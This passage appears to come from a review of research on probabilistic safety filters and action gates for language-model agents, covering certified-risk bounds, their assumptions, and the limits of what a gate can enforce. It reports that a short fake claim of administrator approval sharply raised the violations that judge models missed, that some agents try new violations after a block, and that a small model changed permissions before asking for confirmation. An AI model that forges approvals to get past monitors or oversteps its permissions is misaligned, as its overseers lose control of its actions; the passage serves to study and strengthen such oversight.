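None of the 1,050 filtered runs ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the average rate of harm is therefore below 0.29%, and the rate for each controller is below 2%. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. It succeeded more often with the filter because, when the filter blocked the change, the model went back and asked.

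This is strong evidence that one filter can work with different models, but weaker evidence about unexpected dangers. Baheri and Wei had built two routes to harm into the simulation, one of which was deleting something and then sending an email, and one of their yes-or-no facts recorded whether the agent had made a destructive call. The models were also small, and a more capable agent might be more likely to find a harmful sequence of calls that none of the listed facts records.

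### Testing the substitute assumptions

The first assumption fails if the agent's history affects what happens next in some way that the listed facts leave out. For example, a server might block an account after three failed attempts, while the facts record only whether the last attempt failed. Baheri and Wei let η be the largest total difference between the outcome probabilities for two histories with the same facts. Over a task of T steps, the certified risk then rises by at most

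Tη/2.

In the file-system test, T was 10, the permitted risk was 0.05, and the certified risk was 0.00 to two decimal places. Under this formula, the total stays within the permitted risk only if η is at most 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.01.

The estimate from the logs was 0.08, which would add 0.4 to the risk, but it may be entirely due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the histories at random to remove any real dependence, the 95th percentile of the estimates was still about 0.20. The logs don't show that history matters, but they are far too imprecise to show that η is below 0.01. For a call that succeeds half the time, distinguishing a difference of 0.01 from zero at two standard errors would take about 80,000 uses after each of the two histories.

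The test can detect a large defect. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that records confirmation, the test found a dependence on history in four of the seven combinations it could check. The data can disprove the assumption but not prove it, as with the steepest slope in a set of readings. The estimate also compares only histories with different previous states, so it misses any effect that goes further back.

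Tη/2 is an upper limit on the added risk, and the actual increase may be much smaller. If harm were a listed outcome of a permitted call, even 4,000 harmless uses would leave a worst-case risk of about 3% per use, or 28% over ten uses. A certified risk of 0.00 therefore probably means that no sequence of permitted calls can lead to harm through the listed outcomes. In that case, neither the probabilities nor η matter, and the certificate depends almost entirely on the engineer's lists of what each call can do.

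An interface change can make those lists wrong. Baheri and Wei say that the certificate is valid only while the environment, interface, permissions, chosen facts and definition of harm stay the same. Cloudflare's permissions change would have violated this condition. If an agent had been able to run the database query, an engineer might well have listed a single outcome, a file of the usual size. The confidence set would then have contained only that outcome, however few readings there were. After 11:05 the certificate would still have ruled out a file of any other size.

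If the engineer knows about a change, she can add the new outcomes to the lists and treat the affected calls as unmeasured until there are new logs. The filter becomes stricter but remains valid. An unannounced change is harder to handle because the filter doesn't update itself during operation, and Baheri and Wei leave that to future work.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that filters of this type require known safety dynamics, which the environments of language-model agents don't provide, and they list changes after deployment as an open problem. Baheri and Wei no longer need to know the probabilities in advance, but the possible outcomes must still be known and stay the same.

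### What a filter can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any filter of this kind, even one with perfect information. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a gate that permits or blocks each action before it takes effect and never interferes with an agent that is following the rules. He proves that the gate can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite moment that the gate can detect from what has happened so far.

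A daily limit on payments to one person satisfies both conditions. So does forward invariance, because a system that leaves the safe set does so at a definite time. The rule "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation" does not satisfy them, because the gate may permit a payment that is never confirmed and cannot be undone, or block one that was about to be confirmed.

It can also be impossible to check whether a set of rules forbids anything at all. No program can do this for every set of rules with two counters that can go down as well as up. A program can do it if the counters only go up and the rules meet some further restrictions, as spending limits and quotas do.

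A gate must often rely on a fallible judge, such as a language model that estimates whether an email contains private data. Ray uses conformal prediction to set the judge's threshold, which requires past violations to be exchangeable with future ones. He tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, of which 35 were violations. When he allowed them to miss at most 5% of violations, the resulting thresholds made every judge block everything. This was unavoidable because he used half the data to set the threshold, and half of 35 is fewer than the 19 violations required for a 5% bound.

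Small changes in wording can also strongly affect a judge. Ray added a 16-token claim of prior approval by an administrator to the text without changing the action. The share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges he tested. His guarantee against such attacks requires an upper limit on how much any change of a given length can increase that share. This limit plays the role of a Lipschitz constant, and testing attacks cannot establish it.

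Blocking an action may also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops safely and the other tries a new violation. Nobody can tell them apart using only data from runs without a gate, however much there is.

He also found this effect in practice. In 949 runs of an agent under attack, a strict gate reduced the attacks' success rate from 4.7% to 0.4% but intervened in 78% of calls. In a separate comparison of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it.

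Baheri and Wei's limit on harm already covers such reactions because it applies to every possible agent, including one that responds to a block by trying something worse. But their logs cannot be used to predict how useful a filtered agent will be. The scripted agent that produced the logs never proposed a forbidden call, so the logs gave no sign that the 3-billion-parameter model would respond to a block by asking for confirmation.
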